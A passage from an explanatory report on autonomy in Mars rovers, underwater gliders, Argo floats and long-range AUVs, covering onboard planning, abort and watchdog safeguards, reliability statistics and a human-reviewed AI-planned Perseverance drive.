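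The 90 per cent figure needs some care. Maimone and colleagues also use it, but they break down the first 42.3 km, up to December 2025, by driving mode:

| Mode | What the software does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Chooses a path around rocks and keep-out zones | 31.86 km | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path set by people, but stops at an obstacle | 0.26 km | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path set by people | 9.91 km | 23.4% |

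The higher figure probably includes drives on which the software mapped the ground but people had already chosen the path. If so, the rover chose its own path for about three-quarters of the distance.

Perseverance's longest drive in a single Martian day was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), the drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, and the rover chose its own path for 403 metres of it. People still played a large part in the record by timing the drive to begin as soon as the motors were warm and allowing for the slope of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras' view for as long as possible.

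Perseverance can also drive for several days without new instructions, which is useful over weekends and holidays. In February 2022 it drove 509.75 metres under a three-day plan.

### Rescheduling the day's work

AutoNav chooses where the rover drives, and another program, the On Board Planner, schedules the day's activities. Operators on Earth used to fix the start times, leaving spare time in case an activity overran. If a drive finished early, the rover could stay awake through the spare time, wasting power.

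Since October 2023, operators have been able to send Perseverance a list of activities with rules for when each may run. The rover's planning software can then reschedule them during the day, and decide when the rover sleeps and when to warm its motors. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, say the purpose is to reduce wasted time and energy. According to *Trusted AI on Mars*, the software revises the schedule 16 times a day on average.

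According to JPL, operators set the minimum and maximum battery charge, the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over, and a limit on data. They also mark activities as mandatory or optional and specify which ones depend on others.

Suppose that operators require a 55 per cent charge at handover. An early finish to a drive raises the forecast from 55 to 58 per cent. The planner could then add an optional photograph that uses 2 per cent, but not a measurement that uses 5 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

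The planner takes activities in order of priority and, unlike the Remote Agent's planner, does not revise earlier choices. This needs less computing, but the planner can leave out an activity that would have fit in a different arrangement.

The planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to a paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). This modest gain comes from time and power the rover already had.

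### Finding its own position

A keep-out zone is useful only if the rover's position on the map is right. Visual odometry makes a tiny error with each measurement, and on a long drive these errors can add up to 35 metres. The rover might then stop because a hazard could be close, even when it was far away. It had to send a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it with orbital pictures and sent back the correct position, which could take a day or more.

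JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes an upgrade that lets the rover find its own position. Its cameras take five stereo pairs covering the full circle around the rover. The software turns them into an overhead view and searches for the same terrain on a stored orbital map, much as Perseverance's landing system did on the way down. The process takes about two minutes and finds the position to within about 25 cm. In a test with pictures from 264 earlier stops, the software found the right place every time.

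The rover first used the system in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, and again on 16 February. The calculation runs on a commercial phone processor originally installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but has no protection against radiation. Some of its memory has become faulty. JPL mentions about 25 damaged bits, while Maimone and colleagues count at least 46.

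Engineers wrote software to avoid the faulty memory. The rover also runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February the first run failed a memory check, but the next two gave identical results. Repeating the calculation guards well against random memory errors, but it would not catch a mistake in the map or the matching method, because every run would include it. The test on 264 earlier stops provides the evidence against that kind of mistake.

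JPL suggests that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but daylight and power still limit each day's driving. The record set in June 2025 still stood in October 2026. The upgrade should help most with plans that cover a kilometre or more.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

For the December test, JPL engineers had Claude place the waypoints. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists high-resolution pictures from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and slope data from digital elevation models as the main inputs for the routes.

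Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments. It criticised its draft and revised the waypoints, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format JPL developed for an earlier rover mission. NASA's image description lists seven waypoints on the route for 10 December.

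JPL engineers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One was at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

Claude had not seen those ground pictures, so JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners needs qualifying. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* also shows that human drivers set the first stretch on 10 December, using pictures from the rover. JPL's summary describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", and Kuthunur (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, calls the drive "fully planned" by AI. Both descriptions overstate the AI's role, because Claude planned most of the route and people completed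 and corrected it.

Before sending Claude's plan to Mars, the engineers also ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to Anthropic, the team uses this simulation every day to check the rover's predicted positions and look for hazards along the route. Such a simulation can show that the commands are valid and that the predicted path avoids known hazards, but it is less likely to reveal that sand is looser than the planners believe.

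Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. AutoNav chose the detailed path within keep-in zones, as it would have on a route planned by people, and the rover was given no more authority than on any other autonomous drive.

On NASA's map, the actual track for 10 December closely follows the planned one. But a safe arrival is weak evidence that the waypoints were good, because AutoNav can steer around rocks that the planner missed, as it did at Snowdrift Peak. The engineers' corrections to the plans are better evidence. Two drives are too few to show whether Claude can do the job, but it would be good evidence if, over many drives and different kinds of terrain, the engineers had to correct Claude's plans no more often than plans written by colleagues.

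### How much planning time it saves

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate Claude will cut route-planning time in half. JPL gives no figure, and Vandi Verma, a roboticist at the laboratory, says only that such tools could help rovers drive kilometres at a time "while minimizing operator workload". Kuthunur describes the test as automating labour-intensive work but also gives no figure.

The company that makes the model forecasts that it will halve the time, but gives no measurements to support this. The forecast may be realistic, but the saving would depend on how long engineers spend preparing the data and checking the result.

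JPL had a reason to want AI route planning. The team that operates Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling systems lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025, or 53 per cent of its size according to Maimone and colleagues. Because of budget cuts, JPL could replace only 40 per cent of them.

Anthropic also expects operators to spend less time on training, which could weaken the review. The drivers improved the route between the sand ripples because they could read the ground pictures and judge what the rover needed. People who rarely plan routes may become worse at spotting bad ones, the same risk that New Horizons' managers tried to reduce with regular practice.

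On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over AI safeguards, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Mars drive among the government uses of Claude. Agencies had six months to remove Anthropic's tools, and NASA was among those that told FedScoop they had stopped using them or planned to. Under the order, any further AI route planning would have needed a different model.

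## Gliders and floats: what they do when contact is lost

Perseverance can stop and wait for instructions almost anywhere on its route, but an underwater glider has to surface to receive any. Operators therefore give a glider few choices and strict limits on how long and how deep it may dive. If it exceeds a limit, its software ends the dive and brings it up, which can destroy it under ice.

### One dive

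A glider moves by changing its volume while its mass stays the same, which makes it slightly heavier or lighter than the water around it. Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010) describes a common type, 1.5 metres long and weighing 52 to 56 kg. The model built for depths of up to 200 metres draws about half a litre of seawater into its nose to sink and pushes it out to rise. The 1,000-metre model pumps oil between a tank inside the hull and a bladder outside. Wings turn the vertical motion into forward motion at about 0.4 metres per second. A motor slides a battery pack to adjust the slope, which is normally 26 degrees.

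A typical cycle runs like this:

1. The glider sinks towards its next waypoint. On the way, it estimates its position from its heading, pitch, depth and the time elapsed.
2. At a set depth, or when its altimeter detects the seabed, the pump reverses and the glider rises. It may repeat this zigzag several times before surfacing.
3. At the surface it inflates an air bladder in its tail, which lifts the antenna clear of the water, and takes a GPS fix.
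4. It calls its pilots through the Iridium satellite network, sends a status report and some of its data, and waits a few minutes for orders.
5. It dives again.

The glider also uses the GPS fix to measure the current. Suppose it estimates that after five hours it is 7.2 km east of its starting point, but GPS shows it 1.8 km north of that estimated position. The software attributes the difference to a northward current of 0.1 metres per second (1,800 m ÷ 18,000 s) and steers slightly south on the next stretch.

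Redwing, a newer Slocum glider, set out in October 2025 to circle the world. According to a log from Rutgers University (2026), a partner in the mission, Redwing sank at about 0.22 metres per second on one dive, turned at a depth of 922 metres and rose at about 0.21 metres per second. At those rates, a dive to that depth takes about two hours and 23 minutes. During the call that followed, Redwing took a little over three minutes to send 31 kilobytes, so pilots have to choose which measurements to receive straight away.

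### Limits in a text file

Pilots write a mission as a short text file of "behaviours", such as diving, steering to a waypoint or surfacing. If two behaviours conflict, the one nearer the top of the file takes priority. In the manual's sample mission, the top entry lists conditions for aborting the mission. The table combines some of these with settings from elsewhere in the manual and from Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012).

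| Condition | Limit that triggers an abort |
|---|---|
| Too deep | 1,000 metres, checked every 10 seconds |
| Stuck at one depth | No change for 120 seconds |
| Leak | Sensor reading below 2 volts (normally 2.5) |
| Low battery | 10 volts, or 9 with lithium batteries |
| No sign of having surfaced | 7,000 seconds in the sample mission, 48,600 in the 2012 guide |

Other makers use similar limits. A Seaglider, for example, enters a "recovery state" when it has used a set amount of battery charge, according to *Piloting Parameters*.

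Most surfacings are a routine part of the mission rather than aborts. The sample mission brings the glider up at each waypoint, when it has no waypoints left, and whenever it has gone 20 minutes without contact. A submerged glider is always out of contact, so the last rule in effect limits how long it can operate on its own before surfacing. The software does not have to work out why contact has stopped. Pilots can set a longer interval for deep dives.

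In the sample mission, the glider waits at the surface for up to five minutes for a pilot to type a command. If nobody does, it resumes its mission, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode would keep waiting. A dropped satellite call or a sleeping pilot therefore does not leave the glider drifting among ships. However, a glider with bad orders keeps following them until it next surfaces and a pilot can correct them.

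### From software abort to drop weight

Slocum gliders have three kinds of abort, and each relies on less of the software than the one before. In an ordinary abort, the program ignores the mission file, makes the glider as buoyant as possible, and switches on the GPS and radios. At the surface, the glider reports a code for the cause of the abort and accepts commands.

An "out of band" abort is used when the software may be unreliable. It bypasses the program's two upper layers, which choose behaviours and coordinate the motors, and uses only the basic drivers for each device. The glider then stays at the surface until a person intervenes.

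If the main computer fails completely, a separate timer circuit, or watchdog, takes over. Each GPS fix or pilot keystroke resets the timer. The manual gives the factory setting as 18 hours in one place and as a choice of two or 16 hours in another. If the timer runs out, the circuit starts the air pump and a locator beacon and sends a current through a "burn wire". The current corrodes the wire in about 15 minutes in salt water, or four hours in fresh, and a spring then ejects a 470-gram lead weight. A separate battery pack can power the timer, the burn wire and the beacon if the main supply fails.

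The drop weight is small, so it can offset only a small loss of buoyancy. Lead displaces some water, so dropping 470 grams of it provides about 430 grams of lift. If the pump of a 200-metre model jams at its heaviest setting, the glider is about 260 grams too heavy, assuming it floats neutrally with the pump at mid-stroke. Dropping the weight would leave it about 170 grams light, enough to rise, but it would still sink if more than 170 grams of water had leaked in.

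Releasing the weight is a last resort because the glider cannot dive again until someone recovers it. Even a working pump can add only about 260 grams, too little to make up for the lost weight. The software limits allow a less drastic response first. The sample mission's limit of 7,000 seconds is just under two hours, and the 2012 guide's 48,600 seconds is 13.5 hours, so each expires before one of the watchdog's two possible settings.

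The way the watchdog resets matters as much as its separate battery. Many watchdogs reset on a regular signal from the computer, which shows only that some program is still running. Most of the Remote Agent, for example, was still running when its executive deadlocked. The glider's watchdog resets on a GPS fix or a keystroke, which is evidence that the glider has been at the surface. The circuit can therefore respond to a crashed computer, an endless loop or a jammed pump without distinguishing between them. Unlike the fallbacks on Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, it needs no estimate of the vehicle's position or condition. Dropping the half-kilogram lead weight will not bring the glider up if its way to the surface is blocked or it is caught in a fishing net.

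The beacon uses Argos, a satellite system that can locate a transmitter to within about 100 metres and relays the glider's last GPS position. *Glider Pilot Tools*, a page for pilots at the US fisheries laboratory SWFSC, tells them to check Argos when a glider misses a call.

### Redwing stuck at the surface

Teledyne launched the Redwing glider on 11 October 2025, about 43 miles (69 km) southeast of Woods Hole, Massachusetts, according to Marine Technology News' *Redwing Glider Successfully Launched in Global Ocean Mission* (2025). Teledyne Marine's *Sentinel Flight Data* gives a planned route of about 63,000 km in 1,553 days, with the first leg ending at Gran Canaria after about 148 days, but Redwing got only as far as day 97.

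On 16 January 2026 the glider called in at 10:37 and sent its data as usual, though the log showed its tail fin out of position. At 11:19 it aborted because it was "stuck at surface". The next log from Rutgers University shows that the software repeated the same check every 15 seconds. Each time, it found the glider within half a metre of the surface, far above its working depth of 1,050 metres, and kept the drop weight. Keeping the weight was right, because releasing it would have gained nothing and ruled out any further dive.

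The pilots then ran a basic test mission, which according to the manual is a single dive to three metres. Redwing could not complete it in time and aborted again. By 16:20 it had recorded seven aborts in less than six hours. A pilot had to interrupt the last abort twice by satellite because the first confirmation arrived too late for the software to accept. According to another log from Rutgers University, if nobody typed anything for three minutes, the software began a 12-minute countdown to resuming its missions.

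The data suggested a sudden movement at depth, consistent with a large marine animal hitting the glider and damaging its buoyancy system, according to *Redwing recovery* (2026) from the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), an international network. Redwing could no longer dive but could still report its position, so the pilots now mainly had to make the battery last until a ship could reach it.

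According to Rutgers University's log, the glider Redwing sent two files of about a kilobyte each on 27 April before a pilot told it to call back in 12 hours. Its leak sensors had last reported 74 days earlier, presumably because the pilots had switched off whatever they could. The battery had fallen from 53 to 40 per cent in 101 days, and at that rate it would have lasted most of another year.

On 18 May the request for help reached OceanOPS, the centre in Brest that coordinates ocean instruments, and its staff found that a sailing research vessel, the Malizia Explorer, would pass nearby on its way home from Antarctica. The next day the crew picked up Redwing, which was covered in mussels but had only minor damage. The rescue had taken four months, although the abort had worked within minutes. In May, GOOS said that engineers in Brest would repair the glider and a ship would take it back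 to near where it had stopped, so that it could continue its voyage.

### How often gliders fail

Early gliders were often lost. Eight of the first ten Seagliders never came back, from waters that ranged from open ocean to areas full of sea ice. Of the next twelve, two had been lost by September 2005. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, by Griffiths and Trembanis, cites these figures from a personal communication by Charles Eriksen, who led the Seaglider's development. The fall from 80 to 17 per cent is encouraging, but some of it may be because the newer vehicles had presumably spent less time at sea.

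A larger study, *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014), covers 205 missions by 56 gliders at 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. The data came only from laboratories that had bought their gliders, not from the teams that developed them. A mission counted as aborted if a technical problem ended it early.

| Type | Missions | Aborted | Gliders lost |
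|---|---|---|---|
| Seaglider | 42 | 19 | 7 |
| Slocum, deep | 86 | 28 | 1 |
| Slocum, shallow | 77 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 205 | 63 | 10 |

Owners recovered the glider after at least 53 of the 63 aborted missions, so the fallbacks usually saved the vehicle even when the mission failed. Five of the seven lost Seagliders disappeared in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where there was little chance of an emergency recovery, so the Seaglider's higher losses do not show that its design is worse.

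These totals do not give the odds for a mission of a particular length, because most missions in the study were short. A glider that comes home on schedule after 20 days provides no information about day 40. Brito and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which divides time into intervals and multiplies the survival rates:

S = (n₁ − d₁)/n₁ × (n₂ − d₂)/n₂ × …

Here n is the number of gliders still at sea at the start of an interval and d is the number that fail during it. Suppose 100 gliders set out and, in the first month, 10 fail and 40 others finish as planned. If 10 of the remaining 50 fail in the second month, the chance of lasting two months is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Counting 20 failures among 100 gliders would give 80 per cent.

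By this method, a deep glider had about a 50 per cent chance of completing a 90-day mission, and a shallow one had a 59 per cent chance of completing 30 days. The chance of a glider not being lost within 30 days was 97 per cent for deep models and 90 per cent for shallow ones, but these two figures are very uncertain because only ten gliders were lost.

Leaks caused the most failures, 15, of which 14 were on Slocums. Brito and colleagues suggest that Slocum owners disturbed the seals by opening their gliders more often, while the makers usually serviced Seagliders. Battery and power faults were the next most common cause, followed by the buoyancy pump. After the first few days, the failure rate was nearly constant, so a glider was about as likely to fail in its sixth week as in its fourth. Watching a glider closely at the start of a mission therefore reduces the risk less than it does for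 some propeller-driven AUVs, whose faults tend to appear early.

Sending several gliders raises the chance that at least one survives. If each has a probability p of failing, that chance is 1 − p^N for N gliders. For a 180-day mission, p was about 0.72, and the study found that ten deep gliders were needed for a 95 per cent chance of continuous measurements. Gliders are less likely to fail on shorter missions, so four at a time, replaced every 25 days, would give a 93 per cent chance of covering 360 days. But the formula assumes that gliders fail independently, and a faulty seal shared by a whole batch could cause several to fail together.

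The data are now more than 14 years old and include only 23 missions with second-generation Slocums, none of which was lost. Results also depend on who runs the gliders. The team that developed the Spray, another glider, has published statistics for 297 missions and kept its survey lines off California covered 97 per cent of the time from 2009. Its operators could replace gliders, so this coverage does not contradict the odds for a single vehicle. But it suggests that people who know a design well can keep it working more reliably than the European figures imply.

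### When the surface is covered by ice

Ice is a problem for Argo floats more often than for gliders because floats cannot steer. The Argo network (separate from the Argos satellites) has nearly 4,000 floats, according to GOOS. A typical float drifts at a depth of 1,000 metres. Every ten days it sinks to 2,000 metres, then measures temperature and salinity as it rises to the surface, where it sends the results by satellite. If it comes up under sea ice, the ice can trap it or break its antenna.

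Researchers at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute gave floats in the Weddell Sea a simple way to avoid this:

```
on each ascent:
    measure the temperature between 50 and 20 metres
    if the median is below -1.79 °C:
        stop, store the data and sink again
    otherwise:
        continue to the surface
```

The rule works because sea ice usually lies over water close to its freezing point, which is about −1.87 °C at the surface for a typical Antarctic salinity of 34 grams per kilogram. Using the median prevents one odd reading from determining the result. The float can still be wrong because it does not detect the ice itself. In late autumn the water may be cold enough to trigger the rule before any ice has formed, and the float then misses a contact it could safely have made. A worse error is rising into ice that the temperature did not indicate, which can happen because wind can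 push ice over warmer water and icebergs can drift almost anywhere.

The threshold also has to suit the region. Water with a salinity of 30, which is common near the surface of the Arctic Ocean, freezes at about −1.64 °C. It would never reach the Antarctic threshold of −1.79 °C, so using that setting there would send every float up into the ice.

A float that keeps cancelling its ascents may send nothing all winter, and its owners cannot tell whether it is working or lost. It can send its stored data in spring, but its owners have to estimate where it took each measurement because it had no GPS fixes.

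A glider needs more changes than a float before it can work under ice. The 20-minute rule would repeatedly send it up into the ice. The watchdog would do more harm, because without a GPS fix to reset it, it would eventually release the weight and leave the glider pinned against the underside of the ice. Operators must therefore disable these open-water safeguards or extend their time limits, and give the glider another way to navigate.

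In January 2018 a team led by the University of Washington sent Seagliders and drifting floats to the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. The Seagliders navigated by sound sources moored on the seabed. A signal that takes 20 seconds to arrive has travelled about 29 km, and distances from two or more sources give a position. The clocks must agree, because an error of one second would shift a distance by nearly 1.5 km. The vehicles worked through the winter without contact. By January 2019 the team reported 18 trips beneath the shelf, several reaching more than 40 km in. The expedition showed that gliders could survive there for long periods, but a single expedition is not enough to estimate the odds of losing a glider.

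An Argo float made the longest journey under East Antarctic ice by accident. Australian scientists had released it to study the Totten Glacier, but it drifted west beneath the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves. It spent about eight months there, measuring the water from the seabed to the ice every five days, before it reached open water and sent back its data. Each time the float rose, it hit the ice and so recorded the depth of the ice base. In December 2025 the scientists reported that they had reconstructed its path by comparing these depths with satellite measurements of the shelves. The data showed that warm water was reaching the base of the Denman shelf but not the Shackleton shelf.

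## Replanning at sea: T-REX and long-range underwater vehicles

A glider or a float can measure a plankton bloom only if the bloom lies on its route. Blooms drift and change shape, and so do fronts, the boundaries between waters of different temperature or salinity. A glider's pilots can redirect it when it surfaces, but by then the bloom may have moved. An AUV that replans on board can respond during the dive.

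The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California built T-REX (Teleo-Reactive Executive), a planner for replanning at sea. Kanna Rajan, who helped build it, had been one of the six principals of the Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1. Rajan (2010) writes in *Autonomy* that a support ship can reach an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), whereas nobody could reach Deep Space 1, but that power is scarcer and communication much harder under the sea.

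T-REX had to plan much faster than the Remote Agent, because an AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second covers more than 5 km in an hour, enough to pass right through a bloom.

### Layers that look different distances ahead

Choosing the order of a day's surveys requires a view of the whole mission, but the vehicle can take minutes over it. Firing a water sampler requires a decision within about a second, and what happens five hours later hardly matters. McGann, Py and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, describe how T-REX splits the work accordingly:

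| Layer | Looks ahead | Time to plan | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The whole mission, for example 10 hours | Minutes if necessary | Which goals to pursue, and in what order |
| Navigator | About 60 seconds | 1 second | Which commands to give next, and when to take a sample |
| Vehicle control | Not at all | None | Nothing: it carries out commands and reports the results |

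Goals travel down through the layers and observations travel up. A scientist might ask for a survey of a block of water, with limits on the finish time, the depth and the spacing between survey lines. The Mission Manager turns this request into a series of legs, and the Navigator turns each leg into commands such as "descend", "ascend" and "get a GPS fix".

If the Mission Manager passed down every leg at the start, the Navigator would be committed to steps that might change. If it waited too long, the Navigator would have no time to plan. T-REX therefore hands over a step once its start time falls between

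t + λ and t + λ + π

where t is the present time, λ is the time the lower layer needs for planning and π is how far ahead it looks. With a λ of 1 second and a π of 60 seconds, the Navigator at 1,000 seconds into the mission receives the steps that could start between 1,001 and 1,061 seconds.

Once a second, T-REX compares the plan with the latest observations. Usually they agree, and the software only fills in a detail, such as the moment a descent ended. If they conflict, T-REX uses the observation. For example, if the Navigator's plan puts the vehicle within 30 centimetres of the surface for a GPS fix, but the depth sensor reads one metre, the Navigator discards the plan and makes a new one from the measured depth, probably with a further ascent.

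In an early sea trial, the vehicle had to surface every 100 seconds and could not finish a leg in one dive. Each time it surfaced before reaching its target, the Navigator planned another stretch towards the same point. In the later surveys that McGann and colleagues describe, only the Navigator had to replan, so unexpected events from minute to minute never changed the plan for the next ten hours.

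### Deciding when to take a water sample

MBARI's scientists wanted to sample water from intermediate nepheloid layers, sheets of suspended particles that spread out from the seabed. These layers are patchy and can be kilometres wide but only metres thick, so a sampler that collects water at preset times is likely to miss them. The team installed T-REX and a set of sampling canisters on a Dorado, a 4.3-metre AUV.

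No sensor measures "inside the layer" directly. Two optical sensors measure properties of the water, and the software sorts each reading into one of several types that it learned from earlier missions. T-REX then estimates the probability of being inside with a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring an unseen state from a series of readings:

p(in now) = a × p(reading | in) × [p(in → in) × p(in before) + p(out → in) × p(out before)]

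The software calculates the same for "out", and the factor a scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloudy reading occurs 60 per cent of the time inside the layer and 10 per cent of the time outside, and that the vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of crossing the boundary between readings. It starts with a 10 per cent probability of being inside. One cloudy reading raises that to 44 per cent, so the vehicle is still more likely to be outside. A second raises it to 83 per cent and a third to 96 per cent.

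When "inside" clearly dominates, T-REX checks the other conditions, such as the distance from the last sample. If they hold, it switches the sampler's state from "ready" to "firing". In the vehicle model, firing requires an active sampler, so the planner has a new goal. It selects a canister and schedules the command to fire it. In the example McGann and colleagues give, the sampler ran for one second, 1,431 seconds into the mission. The sample count then rose by one and the state returned to "ready".

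The same probability determines the spacing between survey lines. If the vehicle probably crossed the layer on its last line, it places the next line closer. In a November 2009 survey, the lines were 250 to 500 metres apart where the signal was strong and about 750 metres apart elsewhere, according to Rajan.

During a four-hour survey over Monterey Canyon, T-REX issued 188 commands, about one every 77 seconds. A second survey followed a plume of water flowing out of Elkhorn Slough, a coastal inlet. The sampler did not fire outside the target on either survey. Planning used less than 1 per cent of the capacity of a 367 MHz processor on average, and T-REX had nothing to plan 90 per cent of the time.

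The surveys show that the method works at sea and is fast enough, but they are weaker evidence that it works better than a script. McGann and colleagues did not run a scripted survey through the same water for comparison. They also do not report how often operators stepped in or how often the vehicle crossed the layer without taking a sample.

Rajan's slides also describe the problem of deciding when to fill a vehicle's few canisters. The vehicle may fill the last one at the edge of a layer, just before it reaches the densest part, or wait for a better sample and finish with empty canisters. Rajan proposed weighing each possible sample against those already taken, the survey lines still to come and what scientists know about the shape of such layers. That should spread the samples better, but each choice still depends on a guess about water the vehicle has not yet visited.

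### Keeping up with a drifting patch

To survey a bloom that moves with the current, the vehicle has to aim at where the bloom will be at the end of each leg. In October 2010 the MBARI team released a drifter, a float that moves with the water, and surveyed around it. For a leg of length d, the end point has to shift by

d × v / (s × cos θ)

where v is the drifter's speed, s is the AUV's speed and θ is the angle at which it climbs and dives. At 1.5 metres per second and 25 degrees, an AUV moves forward at 1.36 metres per second, so a one-kilometre leg takes a little over 12 minutes. With a current of 0.1 metres per second, the patch drifts 74 metres in that time. Over a six-hour survey it drifts more than 2 km, and a fixed pattern could finish in entirely different water.

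### Weeks at sea without a ship

A Dorado can run for about 22 hours and needs a ship to launch and recover it, but a bloom can last for weeks. So in 2007 MBARI's engineers began work on Tethys, a slower, more efficient vehicle. It ran its first short mission in December 2009, according to MBARI's *Long-range AUV (LRAUV)*. Unlike a glider, Tethys has a propeller, so it can hold a level course.

Tethys is 2.3 metres long and weighs about 110 kg. Naval Technology's *Tethys-class Long Range Autonomous Underwater Vehicle (LRAUV), USA* reports that one vehicle covered 1,800 km in three weeks at one metre per second, and that a fleet of ten has spent more than 17,000 hours at sea. Operators follow the vehicles through a web page and can send new instructions by satellite whenever one surfaces.

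These vehicles can adapt without a planner like T-REX. Their missions are scripts of layered behaviours, in which higher layers override lower ones. Depth limits and the rule to surface for contact are in layers above the science behaviours. For example, if a science behaviour follows a bloom down to 60 metres but the operators have set a limit of 50, the vehicle levels off at 50. Script writers can change what the vehicle looks for without rewriting the safety rules, and a mistake in the script cannot crash the vehicle's operating system.

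This is enough for some adaptive work. During one experiment, Tethys followed a course designed to map the width and depth of algal blooms, according to MBARI. For its 150th deployment, in 2019, it surveyed Lake Erie for an alga that produces a liver toxin (MBARI, *Long-range autonomous underwater vehicle completes 150th mission*, 2019). In a later project, listed among MBARI's 2022 publications, a vehicle tracked fronts where salty water pushes into fresher water.

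If the software detects a critical fault, it ends the mission and brings the vehicle to the surface to call for help. Surfacing may be difficult if the fault affects how the vehicle climbs and dives. A vehicle that lost all power could also drift underwater, where searchers would struggle to find it, so some emergency systems have their own power supplies. As on gliders, the last resort is a drop weight.

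Raanan (2015) describes a plan for fault protection that would detect an anomaly, diagnose its source, list the possible responses and carry out the best one. The first part installed on board looked for unusual vertical motion without needing a model of how the vehicle should move. This is useful when nobody has foreseen the cause, such as the white shark that struck one of the vehicles in Monterey Bay. In 2019, MBARI was still testing software on a new vehicle, Galene, to spot problems before they caused a failure (MBARI, *Long-range AUV Galene joins the fleet*, 2019).

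The fleet's 17,000 hours at sea show that the vehicles are useful, but not how well they operate without human help. Operators could change a mission whenever a vehicle surfaced, and the total does not measure how often they had to.

### Boaty McBoatface

Britain's National Oceanography Centre developed Autosub Long Range, an AUV that can travel about 2,000 km and dive to 6,000 metres. The six vehicles share the name Boaty McBoatface, which the public chose for a polar ship in an online poll.

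In 2017 one Autosub travelled more than 180 km in three days through a deep current near Antarctica, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2017). In August 2024 two crossed from Iceland to the Scottish island of Harris, while engineers worked around the clock to send them instructions by satellite. "We tell it dive here, travel there, turn on that sensor," one engineer says in BBC News' *Down into the ocean's 'twilight zone' with Boaty McBoatface*. Following a schedule written by people is level E2 on the ECSS autonomy scale, whereas a vehicle run by T-REX is at E4. The Autosub's long range had not led its operators to delegate more decisions to it.

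The engineers cannot send such messages while the vehicle is under ice. It made its first under-ice mission in early 2018, beneath the Filchner Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, the National Oceanography Centre (2018) reported. It was sometimes gone for 48 hours or more. At the end of a mission, it circled 900 metres below the ship while the crew broke a hole in the sea ice, and then they guided it up. Steve McPhail, one of the engineers, told Gizmodo he was relieved each time it appeared "on time, and in the right place".

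In February 2022 it did not appear. Ling (2022), in *Feb 10*, a diary entry from the ship, describes the wait:

| Ship's time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 February, midnight | The vehicle is due back from 20 km inside the Dotson Ice Shelf |
| Until about 10:00 | The team calls it by sound 21 times from different places, with no reply |
| 9 February, midnight | The mission time-out passes, which should make the vehicle abort and surface. A three-hour search finds nothing |
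| Around the following midnight | The team notices satellite messages that have been arriving for half an hour |

The ship took three hours to reach the vehicle and recovered it. The time-out was a sensible rule because it needed no contact or diagnosis, but the vehicle called in almost a day later than the rule implied. By then Ling had assumed it was lost. Ling gives no reason for the delay.

The next campaign took one of the vehicles to East Greenland, where glaciers drop icebergs into narrow fjords. The icebergs and sea ice can pack together into a floating mélange that is too dangerous for ships. The expedition left on 16 July 2026 for six weeks. The vehicle was to dive to 1,500 metres under the mélange and map the underside of the ice and the seabed at the same time, which the National Oceanography Centre (2026) said it had never attempted. The ship and a smaller boat would track the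 underwater vehicles by sound, according to Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission*.

The expedition reached its main fjord, 3-miippugut, and a second campaign will follow, according to the European Geosciences Union's *Robots in the Arctic* (2026). As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the vehicle had completed the mapping dive.

### Why many operators still write scripts

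When a vehicle sends no messages, the plan written before launch is the operators' best evidence of where it is. This advantage of a script helped in the search at Dotson, where the team knew when and where to expect the vehicle and could choose where to call from. They would have had far less information to guide the search if the vehicle had been free to follow an interesting current under the ice.

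A script is also easier to check, because the crew can simulate the route before launch. T-REX needs a model of the vehicle and its tasks, which somebody has to build and maintain. Many missions would gain little from that effort. For example, a fixed grid of lines works well for mapping the seabed, which does not move during a survey.

T-REX's builders reply that a script only seems simpler. For the four-hour survey over Monterey Canyon, an operator would have had to write all 188 commands beforehand, with no guarantee that the sampler would fire inside the layer. This is a strong argument for replanning onboard when the target is thin and moving, but it does not apply to mapping the seabed.

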